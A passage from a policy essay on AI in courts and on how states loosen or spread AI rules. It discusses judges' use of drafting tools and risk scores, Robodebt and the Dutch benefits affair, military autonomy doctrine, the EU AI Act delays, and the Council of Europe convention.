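Cost per case matters most for small disputes. Someone who is owed €400 will usually drop the claim if pursuing it costs €600. Courts have no record of these abandoned claims, so the people who give them up are as hard to count as the patients who died waiting for a drug. Cheaper procedures would help them most, and their cases are often simple enough for AI to prepare well. The EU nevertheless classifies software that drafts small-claims decisions as high-risk, because its output is so close to the final decision.

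Regulatory competition could have some force in commercial disputes, because companies can agree to avoid a slow court. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a private dispute-resolution body, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction cases argued only in writing. The software analyses the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews and issues. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 countries enforce foreign arbitral awards, with few grounds for refusal. Two European firms could therefore choose a fast forum abroad and enforce the result at home, although the AI Act may still apply to the foreign provider if people in the EU use its system's output.

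A country could lose legal business to faster courts abroad, along with the precedents its commercial judges would have set. But this threatens only a small part of what courts do. People accused of theft and parents who disagree about custody, for example, cannot choose a faster court in another country.

A court that adopts AI late may also find it harder to copy earlier users than a hospital would. A Brazilian drafting tool is built for Brazilian statutes and writes in Portuguese, so it is of little direct use to a court in Milan. Lessons about procedure, such as which errors judges overlook and how much time checking takes, are easier to apply elsewhere. The spillover share (s) depends on whether courts publish those lessons, and so far they have published very little.

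### What judges have gained from AI so far

The largest claims of savings come from China. Xu Jianfeng, who directed the Supreme People's Court's information centre, wrote in 2022 that "smart courts" had reduced judges' workload by more than a third between 2019 and 2021. He also claimed savings of 1.7 billion working hours for citizens and over 300 billion yuan. Chinese courts accepted roughly 96 million cases in those three years, so the claimed time savings average about 18 hours per case. That is believable for someone who files online and attends by video instead of travelling to court twice, especially during a pandemic. But the figures don't separate the AI's contribution from that of online filing and video hearings, which are also part of smart courts. They also come from an official responsible for the programme, and nobody outside it has reproduced them.

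In *How Do Judges Use Large Language Models? Evidence from Shenzhen*, John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li (2024) studied a court that had built its own language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to write judicial opinions. They found that the judge regularly makes a provisional decision first, the model then writes reasons for it, and the judge revises the text. A person therefore still makes the decision in practice. Liu and Li worry, however, that a judge whose first impression is wrong will become surer of it after reading a fluent argument in its favour. A judge who has to write the reasons might notice while writing that they are unsound. Liu and Li's experiment with real judges gave mixed evidence on whether reasons written by the model make judges surer of a wrong first impression.

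Whether AI could judge well by itself is a separate question. In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war-crimes case that earlier researchers had put to 31 American federal judges. Versions of the case varied in whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the ruling under appeal followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, and the reverse was true of the judges. Posner and Saran tried several ways of instructing the model to behave more like the judges, with little success.

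Many people would say the software did better, since a likeable defendant is no less guilty of a war crime. Posner and Saran are more cautious, because judges may use sympathy to soften a rule that produces an unjust result. GPT-4o is now an old model. In a 2026 follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, they gave GPT-5 a case about which state's law applied to a car accident. It reached the legally correct result every time, while federal judges did so about half the time. Both experiments used short files with the facts already settled, whereas in a real trial someone first has to decide which witnesses to believe.

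These results support treating different kinds of cases differently. Software that applies rules strictly is well suited to payment orders, where the parties mostly want equal treatment. It is much less suited to sentencing, where legislators have deliberately left judges room to consider the individual offender.

### Risk scores and the judges who used them

The United States has the longest experience with prediction in courts, and it has no national rule on it. Many American courts use scores that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a hearing. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consider a commercial score at sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence.

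In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) estimated how much an algorithm's predictions could improve bail decisions in New York City. Because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released, they compared judges who received similar cases but differed in strictness. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose later behaviour was on record. They then had an algorithm pick the riskiest of them for jail until the jailing rate matched that of a stricter judge, and compared the results. In a citywide simulation, the algorithm could reduce crime (including failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime.

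Those are large benefits for a state to give up, but they came from a simulation in which judges followed the algorithm. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, studied real sentencing in Virginia, where judges received risk scores for some felony defendants but could ignore the scores. It found that high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, but found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also appeared to rely on the scores less over time.

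Age was part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more often, so the algorithm scored them as risky, but judges have long given them shorter sentences because they consider them less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier researchers may have counted some of these choices as prediction errors. Virginia could have gained more of the predicted benefit by binding judges to the score, but only by locking up more young offenders for longer. Some of the apparent loss from human discretion therefore reflects a disagreement about what sentences are for.

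Researchers would find it hard to repeat the New York study in France, because comparing judges by leniency is close to what the country's 2019 law forbids. The ban may protect judges from pressure and stop rich litigants from choosing a friendly court. But it also makes it harder to find out how inconsistent human judges are, and without knowing that, nobody can say whether AI would do better.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare-benefits affair

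The two best-known disasters of automated justice happened in government offices, not courts, but they are relevant here because judges had to deal with the consequences.

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and used a simple rule rather than AI. The rule divided a person's yearly income, taken from tax records, evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported while on benefits. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing in the other half, when she received benefits. The rule would assign her earnings of A$500 in every fortnight. If each dollar above A$100 reduced the benefit by 50 cents, the scheme would calculate an overpayment of A$200 for each of her 13 fortnights on benefits and bill her for A$2,600 that she did not owe.

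Officials had used averaging before, but they had usually checked with employers. Robodebt left recipients to prove the calculation wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

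In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud and ordered many to repay everything they had received, often because of a small mistake on a form. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to choose which applications officials should check, and non-Dutch nationality raised an applicant's risk score. An official then reviewed the file but, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), was not told why the model had flagged it. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

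AI helped select the Dutch victims, but people chose the harsh reading of the law that led to the ruinous repayments. Human judges at the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing demands until October 2019, and the court later acknowledged its own failure. In Australia, members of an appeals tribunal found from 2017 onwards that debts based on averaging were unlawful. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme, which ended only after the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court in November 2019.

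The two affairs weaken the idea that a human judge is enough to prevent injustice, but they support keeping courts independent of the systems they review. An Australian tribunal member could recalculate a pensioner's income and see that the official figure was wrong. If tribunals had relied on the same software to prepare their cases, they would probably have repeated the error. A state that automates both its benefits office and the courts that hear the appeals should at least avoid using the same data and supplier for both.

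### Do judges defer to the machine?

Reserving decisions to judges protects very little if they simply sign what the software produces. Palmirani argues in the Italian journal *Questione Giustizia* that algorithmic tools are more than technical support because they influence the conditions under which judges decide. Software that summarises a case file determines which facts the judge sees first and which she may never see.

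The evidence on risk scores does not show judges deferring to them blindly. If anything, the judges studied followed the scores less than the designers had hoped. Virginia's judges departed from the scores when they disagreed with them. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023) found that giving a judge a risk assessment had little overall effect on bail decisions.

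But a judge can ignore a score without any extra work, whereas rejecting a finished draft means writing another. For a Brazilian judge with eight more decisions to make that day, that is a strong reason to sign. Studies of risk scores therefore probably understate how far judges will defer to drafts. The same problem arises when officers approve strikes from a list that software has prepared, although a litigant, unlike the target of a strike, can appeal.

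Courts can add to the pressure on judges to follow the software. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2022 that Chinese judges who rejected the system's recommendation had to explain why in writing. Later that year, the Supreme People's Court affirmed that judges may decline AI help, but it also promoted the warnings about unusual rulings. A judge who expects a superior to see each warning may find it safer to agree with the software. The court wants the warnings because they can catch bribery and carelessness, so they may help litigants in some cases and harm them in others.

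The order of work also matters. A judge who reads a machine's draft first may never form a view of her own. In the Shenzhen sequence she forms one first, but the software may then give her too much support for it. The EU's exception for checking tools suggests a third arrangement, in which the judge writes the draft and the software only identifies factual questions she has not addressed. This saves the least time, but it gives her a reason to reconsider and leaves the decision and the reasoning to her.

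A court can measure how much its judges defer to AI if it keeps the right records. Brazil's automatic logs could show how often judges change an AI draft, but not whether they change the right ones. Suppose 95% of drafts are correct and judges accept 95% unchanged. They may have caught every bad draft, or they may have rejected one in 20 at random and let nearly all the errors through. To find out which, a court could plant mistakes in drafts for closed cases and count how many the judges catch. If they catch most of them, litigants are getting the protection the law promises. If they miss most of them, the court needs to give judges more time per case or let the software do less.

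## How states loosen their restrictions under pressure

A government can weaken a restriction without repealing it. It can add an exception, replace precise wording with vaguer wording, or postpone the rule's start. If the rule comes from a treaty, it can withdraw. Ministers who do any of these usually mention their rivals, but this is weak evidence that rivals caused the change, because the ministers could have made the same argument while they kept the rule. Better evidence would be a change in the foreign competitor shortly before the rule was loosened, and similar reactions from other countries that face the same competitor.

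### An exception to Britain's rule on human involvement

Britain's rule was loose from the start. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can be involved by supervising the system in real time or by setting its operating limits in advance. The policy's example is a ship whose defences may have to fire at incoming hypersonic missiles faster than a person could react. An officer who fixes the area, time and type of target before launch could therefore satisfy the rule even if nobody watches the attack.

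The phrase "context appropriate" predates the policy. Computer Weekly's *Minister refuses to rule out fully autonomous lethal weapons* reports that Baroness Goldie, a defence minister, used it in the House of Lords in November 2021, when peers asked whether a human would always take part in decisions to kill. In January 2022 the campaign group UNA-UK complained that the government had earlier said it had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons, and now offered only "a highly caveated commitment". In September 2022 Goldie said officials were still working out what "context appropriate" meant, according to Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022). The UK government told the United Nations in 2024 that it had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons, but it defined these as weapons without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility,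 so the pledge depends on the same undefined phrase.

Around the beginning of June 2026, British ministers were reconsidering whether humans must always choose targets, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. Some officials wanted human involvement to become optional. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, said there must be a human in the loop but Britain must be able to remove the human when required, because its adversaries would not accept the same limits. According to in.gr's *Το αμφιλεγόμενο σχέδιο του βρετανικού στρατού για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account of the interview, he added that this did not contradict official policy.

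Carns has a point, since the 2022 policy already allows some attacks that nobody supervises. The exception would mainly change how commanders have to justify them. At present, a commander who launches a drone that searches for its own targets must be able to explain how human involvement was appropriate to the context. If involvement became optional "when required", the commander would only have to show that the situation was urgent, which is easy to claim in a war. The risk also extends beyond the battlefield. In May 2026, two Ukrainian drones hit an oil facility in Latvia by mistake. Western officials thought Russian electronic warfare might have caused the drones to select the wrong target, in.gr reports.

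The ministry had begun another review in February, but it concerned different rules. The Ministry of Defence's *Review of the regulatory system governing uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence* (2026) asked companies which safety and operating regulations were too slow or expensive to comply with, and did not mention the 2022 policy. A companion page, *Review of MOD legislation governing autonomous systems* (2026), cites the prime minister's target of cutting the administrative costs of regulation by 25% and calls for rules that are "as permissive and simple as possible". techUK's *Call for evidence* (2026) invited the technology trade body's members to share their answers. UK Defence Journal reports that the defence industry minister, Luke Pollard, said in July that the aim was to ease the burden on industry, and that a bill before Parliament would help the ministry test such systems.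 Domestic deregulation and complaints from companies explain this review well, but they don't explain Carns's statement, because a firm that wants faster permission for test flights gains little from a change in who chooses targets.

The government had distrusted its rivals for years before his statement, so distrust doesn't explain the timing either. When a Lords committee urged caution on AI weapons, ministers replied that adversaries were "unlikely to be as responsible" but kept their own limits, according to Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting ‘responsibly’ on military AI*. In its June 2025 strategic defence review, the government expected competitors to ignore common ethical standards, yet Pollard told MPs that Britain would always comply with humanitarian law, Westminster Brief records. The new factor by 2026 was evidence from Ukraine that autonomy helps drones get through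 jamming. A rival's attitude may therefore matter less than proof that the forbidden method works. Carns's claim about adversaries has since gained some support. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, relay a report that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July, apparently the first documented case of its kind in that war.

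The reconsideration began under Keir Starmer, so the change of government did not prompt it. Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister during the summer, and the defence ministry had two new secretaries of state in quick succession, as Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) recounts. Burnham has since expanded military AI. Cole and Wilkinson report that an agreement of 24 August lets Britain train its systems on Ukrainian battlefield data, and that the new Defence Investment Plan allocates more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030. The spending adds to the pressure for an exception, since a ministry that buys autonomous weapons will want to use them fully, but the agreement reduces that pressure by giving Britain some of what Ukraine has learned without Britain having to use the weapons for years itself. In the waiting model, the agreement raises the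 spillover share, s, and so reduces what Britain loses through restraint.

Meanwhile the Ministry of Defence is speeding up the decisions that people still make. In January 2026 it named 26 companies that will develop decision software for Asgard, a programme to help the army find and strike targets faster, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. The ministry's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) describes a network meant to connect sensors and weapons across the forces, with the aim of acting faster than adversaries. People still have a role in these plans. In a hypothetical example from POST, Parliament's office for science and technology, enemy drones slip past a warship towards an island base, and human "deciders" at a headquarters confirm the threat. But if the software sends them more threats than they can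 examine, the rule requiring human involvement can lose most of its effect without any formal exception.

### France's change of wording

For several years France held that an operator must intervene in every decision to engage a target, according to the French magazine Entrevue. French officials now prefer a less precise standard, "meaningful" or "appropriate" human control, which requires an operator to understand well enough how the system works and what it will do. Rear Admiral Vincent Sébastien, deputy director of the defence ministry's AI agency, presented this approach on 12 November 2026.

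The two doctrines differ in what an inspector could check. Suppose 30 drones attack a French base and an operator authorises the guns to fire at anything that enters a certain zone in the next five minutes. Under the older doctrine, the unit has broken the rule 30 times, and an inspector could prove it from the firing log. Under the newer one, it has probably complied, because the operator knows what the guns can do and what is in the zone, and this is a sensible result for air defence. But suppose the operator sends 30 drones to look for vehicles over 400 square kilometres for two hours. The older doctrine forbids this too, but under the newer one nobody can say in advance how much the operator must understand. Vaguer wording can fix an unreasonable result in one case but leave another case undecided, and the army will usually be the first to decide it.

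Entrevue attributes the change partly to Ukraine, where drones arrive in large numbers and leave little time to react. Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code* likewise argues that the speed of modern war moves people from making each decision to setting limits in advance and monitoring the system, without anyone having chosen this. The argument is persuasive for intercepting missiles and drone swarms, but it would justify only an exception for air defence, and France adopted wording that covers all weapons.

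The dates also suggest that the war sped up a change that had already begun. In April 2021, ten months before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the French defence ministry's ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted partly autonomous ones, which could identify and engage targets within limits set by a commander. Competitors also influence France's position. Entrevue reports that Paris wants international rules but does not want to be bound by limits that its main strategic competitors ignore.

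A country may also loosen its own rule because it wants wording that many other states will sign. *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, by Article 36, a British group that campaigns for limits on weapons, describes draft UN rules that call for "appropriate human judgement and control". France supports negotiating on that draft, and its new doctrine uses nearly the same words. Such wording can weaken a national rule but still strengthen the international one if states that now have no limit agree to it.

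Lobbying by arms makers is a weaker explanation for loosened restrictions than one might expect. At the Eurosatory arms fair near Paris, Armin Papperger, head of the German manufacturer Rheinmetall, called for binding global limits and said that a human should have the last word, the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports. He said that a human takes the final decision in every system his company makes. He has a commercial interest in this position, because a global rule would also bind competitors who might sell systems without that control. We cannot tell from his statement what companies ask for in private or what newer drone firms want, but we can see that a large manufacturer can prefer a common limit to an unregulated market.

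### The EU's later dates

Postponing a rule is politically easier than loosening it in other ways because nobody has to argue that the rule is wrong. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026 for the listed purposes and in August 2027 for products such as medical devices. The amending regulation of July 2026, known as the Omnibus, delayed the first date by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

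The delay can leave some systems exempt even after it ends. Under the Act's transitional clause, a system already on the market when the duties begin has to meet them only if its maker later changes its design significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company that starts selling recruitment software in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years, while a competitor that starts in January 2028 has to meet them at once. The exemption may not last, because makers update AI products often and a large enough update would end it. Firms still have a reason to launch before the deadline and keep later changes small.

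The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. The Act sets general requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight, and relies on European standards bodies to turn them into tests that companies can carry out. A company that meets the standards can presume that it complies with the law. The Commission had asked for the standards by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that deadline. Several member states were also late in appointing the authorities that would enforce the Act. Without standards, a small manufacturer would have had to guess what "an appropriate level of accuracy" meant and risk a fine for guessing wrong.

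Companies had also lobbied for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause. The Commission publicly refused, then proposed a postponement in November. By then foreign competition had become part of the argument. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had warned in a 2024 report for the Commission that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in technology. The American government was also attacking EU digital rules as a burden on American companies.

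The missing standards and competition each explain part of the delay. If legislators had only been waiting for the standards, they could have let the duties start soon after the standards were ready. The Commission proposed this, with the new dates as final deadlines, but Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates, so the duties will not start sooner if the standards are finished early. If competition had been the only concern, legislators would probably also have weakened the bans and the duties on developers of general-purpose models, since those rules also bind European firms that compete with American ones. They left most of these rules in force. The missing standards largely determined which duties were postponed. Lobbying and fear of falling behind help explain why governments postponed them instead of starting on time with lenient enforcement.

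### Leaving the mine treaty

Five states on or near Russia's border went further and left the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines. These mines resemble autonomous weapons in that they go off without anybody choosing the victim. A state may leave the convention six months after notifying the United Nations.

| State | Notice given | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
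| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

In March 2025 the Baltic and Polish defence ministers jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, because the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. They wanted their forces free to use every weapon that might help defend their territory. Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, described Russia as a long-term danger to all of Europe.

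Russia never joined the treaty and has kept millions of mines throughout its existence. These five states joined anyway, so a rival's freedom to use a weapon is not enough to make restraint impossible. Finland joined as late as 2012 and then destroyed about a million mines. The five decided to leave when they came to think a Russian attack was more likely.

For a state deciding whether to stay in a treaty banning mines, the chance of invasion matters more than the size of its rival's stockpile. Suppose the treaty is worth 1 a year to the state, in civilians spared and good relations with other members, and that fighting an invasion without mines would cause it an extra 100 in damage. If the yearly chance of invasion is 0.2%, the expected damage from staying is 0.2 a year and the state should stay. At 3%, the expected damage is 3 and it should leave. The break-even point is 1%. The number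 of mines the neighbour owns matters only if it affects the chance of invasion or the damage. The war in Ukraine probably raised both figures. Russia showed that it would invade a neighbour, and its minefields slowed Ukraine's counter-offensive in 2023, which showed how useful mines still are to a defender.

The treaty's exit clause also gave states a reason to leave early. If a state is at war when its six months' notice ends, it remains bound until the war is over. The drafters wanted to stop members from leaving when they were most tempted to lay mines, but the rule also means that a government that fears an attack in a few years has to leave while it is still at peace. Ukraine was already at war and could not withdraw until the war ended. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, which the text does not provide for.

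The other explanations are weak. A change of government can hardly explain five withdrawals under coalitions with different politics, and Finland's parliament approved withdrawal by 157 votes to 18. Manufacturers also had little to gain, because the weapon was cheap and few European companies still made it.

Norway also faced a threat from Russia but stayed in the mine ban treaty. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, regretted Finland's decision to leave and argued that weaker commitments in Europe would make it easier for warring parties elsewhere to use mines again. Norway would have less need for mines than Finland, because its land border with Russia is just under 200 kilometres long and Finland's is about 1,340. Norway had also been one of the treaty's strongest supporters from the start, so leaving would have done more damage to its reputation. A direct threat therefore made withdrawal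 much more likely, but not inevitable.

### Germany's armed drones

Germany's long refusal to arm its drones tests how far allies and competitors can move a reluctant government. The United States had carried out drone strikes since 2001 and Britain since 2008. German defence ministers began asking for armed drones in the early 2010s, but the Social Democrats would not agree without a thorough legal and ethical debate. In 2018 Germany leased weapons-capable Heron TP drones from Israel but left them unarmed. In December 2020 the Social Democrats again refused to agree, and their co-leader, Norbert Walter-Borjans, said the line between protecting soldiers and killing by joystick was very thin.

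In November 2021, three months before Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany's Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats agreed in their coalition programme to allow armed drones. The parliamentary budget committee released about €150 million for the missiles and related work on 6 April 2022, after the invasion had begun, so many people mistakenly remember the decision as a response to the war. The war may have hastened the funding and silenced some critics.

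A change of government better explains the reversal, even though the Christian Democrats, who had wanted armed drones for years, had just left office. The parties that reversed the policy included the Social Democrats, who had blocked armed drones. They could do so because they wrote the conditions themselves. The drones were to protect German soldiers on missions abroad, and the programme rejected extrajudicial killings and lethal autonomous weapons wholly beyond human control. The Social Democrats no longer objected to a pilot firing from a distance, but they still opposed letting a machine decide alone.

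Foreign competition explains Germany's change of policy poorly. Allies and rivals flew armed drones for more than a decade while Germany abstained, and the 2021 agreement did not follow a rival's introduction of a new weapon. German soldiers in Afghanistan and Mali lacked a form of protection that their allies had, but those allies could often supply air support. This made abstention tolerable for Germany, though it would not have been for a country defending its own territory alone.

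### Which restrictions held

The Omnibus also tightened the Act by adding the ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent and another on systems that make child sexual abuse material. Both apply from December 2026. Pressure for them grew early in 2026, after users of the social network X used its chatbot Grok to undress women and children in photographs. The Omnibus did not postpone the Act's earlier prohibitions, such as the one on detecting employees' emotions, which have applied since February 2025.

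Comparing the two halves of the regulation is useful because the legislators, the year and the foreign competitors were the same. Unlike the high-risk duties, the bans did not need a long technical standard before companies could obey them, and the people harmed by the banned practices could be identified and could tell their stories. Europe also gives up very little if other countries allow such images. The high-risk duties would have protected people who may never know that software rejected their job application, while the companies that had to pay for compliance knew they were affected.

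Of the military limits on AI, the one on nuclear weapons has held best. The British government stood by its commitment to human political control of its nuclear arsenal in the same reply to the Lords that warned of irresponsible adversaries. Carns asked for an exception for targeting, where a few seconds or a broken radio link can decide whether a strike succeeds. A delay of a few seconds matters far less when leaders are deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons.

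A restriction can also survive on paper because it requires very little. Britain's 2021 phrase outlasted several ministers and a war in Europe, partly because it is flexible. Pollard has repeated it in Parliament, according to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*. An inspector could have checked compliance with France's older doctrine, but that doctrine did not last. Counting the rules still in force would therefore overstate how much restraint remains.

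There are few cases, and governments that keep a rule attract less attention than those that drop one. Still, the restrictions that held were in operation or ready to apply, and the state lost little by keeping them even if its rivals did not follow. The ones that weakened were either unfinished, like the EU's high-risk duties, or seriously disadvantaged the state in a situation that the government had come to think more likely, like Finland's mine ban. Germany's case fits neither description, since its parties changed their minds after a long domestic argument. Foreign competition was present in every case, but usually for years before the rule changed.

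## How limits on civil uses spread between countries

Foreign competition can tighten rules as well as loosen them. A firm that has to meet strict conditions in one large market may find it cheaper to meet them everywhere, and other governments then have less reason to keep their own rules loose. This works well for products traded across borders, but many restrictions on AI use concern what a doctor or judge may do with a product. Those restrictions spread mostly when governments copy or negotiate them.

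### How a large market exports its rules

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of rules through markets the Brussels effect, after the seat of the EU's main institutions. The authorities in a market too large for firms to abandon set stricter rules than other countries and can enforce them. Firms find it expensive to make one version for that market and another for everyone else, so they sell the strict version everywhere, even though other countries' laws don't require it. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, add that demand must not fall much when the rules raise a product's price or remove a feature. Otherwise firms may leave the strict market or make a cheaper version for other countries.

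Suppose a company sells software to hospitals inside and outside the EU. The functions that EU law requires cost it €2,000 a year per hospital, and maintaining a second version without them would cost €3 million a year. With 500 hospitals outside the EU, a second version would save only €1 million a year, so the company sells the EU version everywhere. With more than 1,500, a second version would save money overall. A rule is therefore less likely to spread if it adds a lot to the cost of serving each customer, or if the company has many customers elsewhere.

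In 1995 the political scientist David Vogel described a related process, the California effect. California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, so carmakers had to build cleaner cars to sell there. They then had less to lose from similar limits elsewhere, and something to gain if competitors had to make the same investment. Congress later raised national standards towards California's. The Brussels effect can change products abroad without changing foreign law (a de facto effect), whereas in the California effect firms also help to change the law (a de jure effect).

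Other scholars predict a race to the bottom, in which governments loosen their rules to attract business. In the 1890s New Jersey drew companies from other states with a lenient company law and low fees, and Delaware copied it. When New Jersey tightened its law in 1913, companies turned to Delaware. They lost no customers by doing so, because a company registered in Delaware can do business in every state. A carmaker, by contrast, must meet California's exhaust limits to sell there, wherever it is based. Competition is therefore more likely to loosen rules that depend on where a firm is based, and to spread strict rules that depend on where it sells. The AI Act's rules mostly depend on where a system is sold or used, which protects them from this kind of race.

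### A mammogram reader and a court's drafting tool

The Brussels effect works very differently for software that reads mammograms than for software that a court has built to draft its judgments.

| Step | Mammogram reader | Court's own drafting tool |
|---|---|---|
| Large market | International makers want European hospitals as customers | The court is its own supplier |
| Strict rules | EU device law, and the AI Act from August 2028 | The AI Act from December 2027 |
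| Expensive to split | The maker would have to test and update two versions | Language and law already separate the tools |
| One global product | Likely | Almost impossible |

A company that has documented its medical software's training data, run a trial and built in logs for the EU has little reason to make a worse-documented version for Brazil, so Brazilian patients benefit from a European rule. But abroad, the rule affects only the product's features, not how hospitals use it. The EU version may let a radiologist reject the software's result, but a hospital elsewhere can decide not to have a radiologist check it. Bans spread even less, because they leave no compliant product to export. A firm that may not sell emotion-detection software to European employers can keep selling it to employers elsewhere.

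This process barely begins for the court's tool, because a company can supply courts in São Paulo without meeting the rules that apply in Milan. Siegmann and Anderljung similarly expected EU rules to spread through certain legal technology but less through various government applications. Some components are used internationally, such as transcription software and the general language models beneath many drafting tools. If their makers adopt European standards of accuracy and record-keeping, foreign courts will get the improvements too, but this would not oblige judges to read the drafts the tools produce.

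Courts depend on one another when they extradite suspects or enforce foreign judgments. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights stopped Britain from deporting the preacher Abu Qatada to Jordan because there was a real risk that his trial there would use evidence obtained by torture. A court could one day refuse to send someone to a country where software decides guilt. That would put some pressure on that country, but only in the minority of cases that cross a border.

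### The 2022 forecast and what followed

While the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung expected parts of it to change both products and laws abroad. Its duties for high-risk systems would cover an estimated 5% to 15% of the EU's AI market. They thought products abroad were most likely to change in the case of medical devices, some systems for managing workers, certain legal technology and some biometric systems. They thought China was more likely than the United States to copy the Act, because China had borrowed from EU law before, but they did not expect China to copy the protections against the state.

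They had a strong precedent in the EU's 2016 data-protection regulation. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) credit it with influencing company policies and government regulation in at least 120 countries. The main prediction about AI products is still untested because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties. Firms may be preparing for them, but until companies have to build the strict version of a product, it is unclear whether they would sell that version everywhere.

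South Korea offers the best support so far for the prediction about laws. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, resembles the EU's law in structure but is much weaker. It requires risk management, human oversight and explanations for "high-impact" AI, which includes medical devices, hiring and loan decisions, and it covers foreign firms whose systems affect the Korean market. But it bans no practice outright, and its fines stop at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), while the EU's can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least a year. The resemblance does not prove that Korea copied the EU, since Korean legislators had introduced AI bills in 2020, before the Commission published its proposal.

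The forecast that parts of the EU's AI Act would spread was reasonable, but other governments have copied its categories more readily than its penalties, and some have moved away from its approach. Vietnam passed a law in December 2025 that sorts AI systems by risk. Canada's bill on high-impact AI died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, and Japan passed a law that year that promotes AI and has no penalties for companies. Colorado adopted duties for high-risk systems in 2024 but postponed them before they took effect. China has issued separate rules for particular services instead of a single act like the EU's.

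### A treaty for public bodies

A treaty can cover the courts and benefits offices that market pressure does not affect. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to private firms acting for them (Council of Europe, 2024). Authorities must document systems that can significantly affect human rights. People must get enough information to contest a decision that such a system made or "substantially informed", and must be able to complain to a competent authority. Parties must also try to keep AI from undermining judicial independence and access to justice.

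These duties could have helped the parents in the Dutch childcare-benefits affair, where even the officials did not know why the model had flagged a file. They might not have applied to Australia's Robodebt, because the convention defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its output, and Robodebt used a fixed formula. A government could therefore cause the same injustice with simpler software that the convention does not cover.

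The convention prohibits no use of AI. Each party decides for itself which uses are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and must assess whether those uses need a ban or moratorium. For private companies acting on their own account, a party may either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU will apply the principles through the AI Act. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) warns that the convention's unclear scope could make the law less predictable, especially because private firms develop so much AI.

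The convention does not cover national defence. The European Commission's proposal for concluding the treaty, on EU Monitor, attributes this to the Council of Europe's statute, so the negotiators did not have to concede it to any particular army. Parties also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security. Opinio Juris calls this a "blanket exemption", which is slightly too strong because such activities are still expected to respect human-rights law. But a security service can avoid all the convention's procedures. National laws often have the same gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds exclusions like the EU's across its sample, and notes that states often govern military AI through unpublished documents, so outsiders cannot tell whether a state has secret rules or none at all.

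Enforcement is mild. Each party must have an independent national body to oversee compliance and must report to the other parties within two years of joining. Governments settle disputes by negotiation, and a party can leave with just over three months' notice. A federal country may also limit how far the treaty binds its constituent states. That could matter in the United States, where state courts handle most criminal cases, including many in which judges use risk scores.

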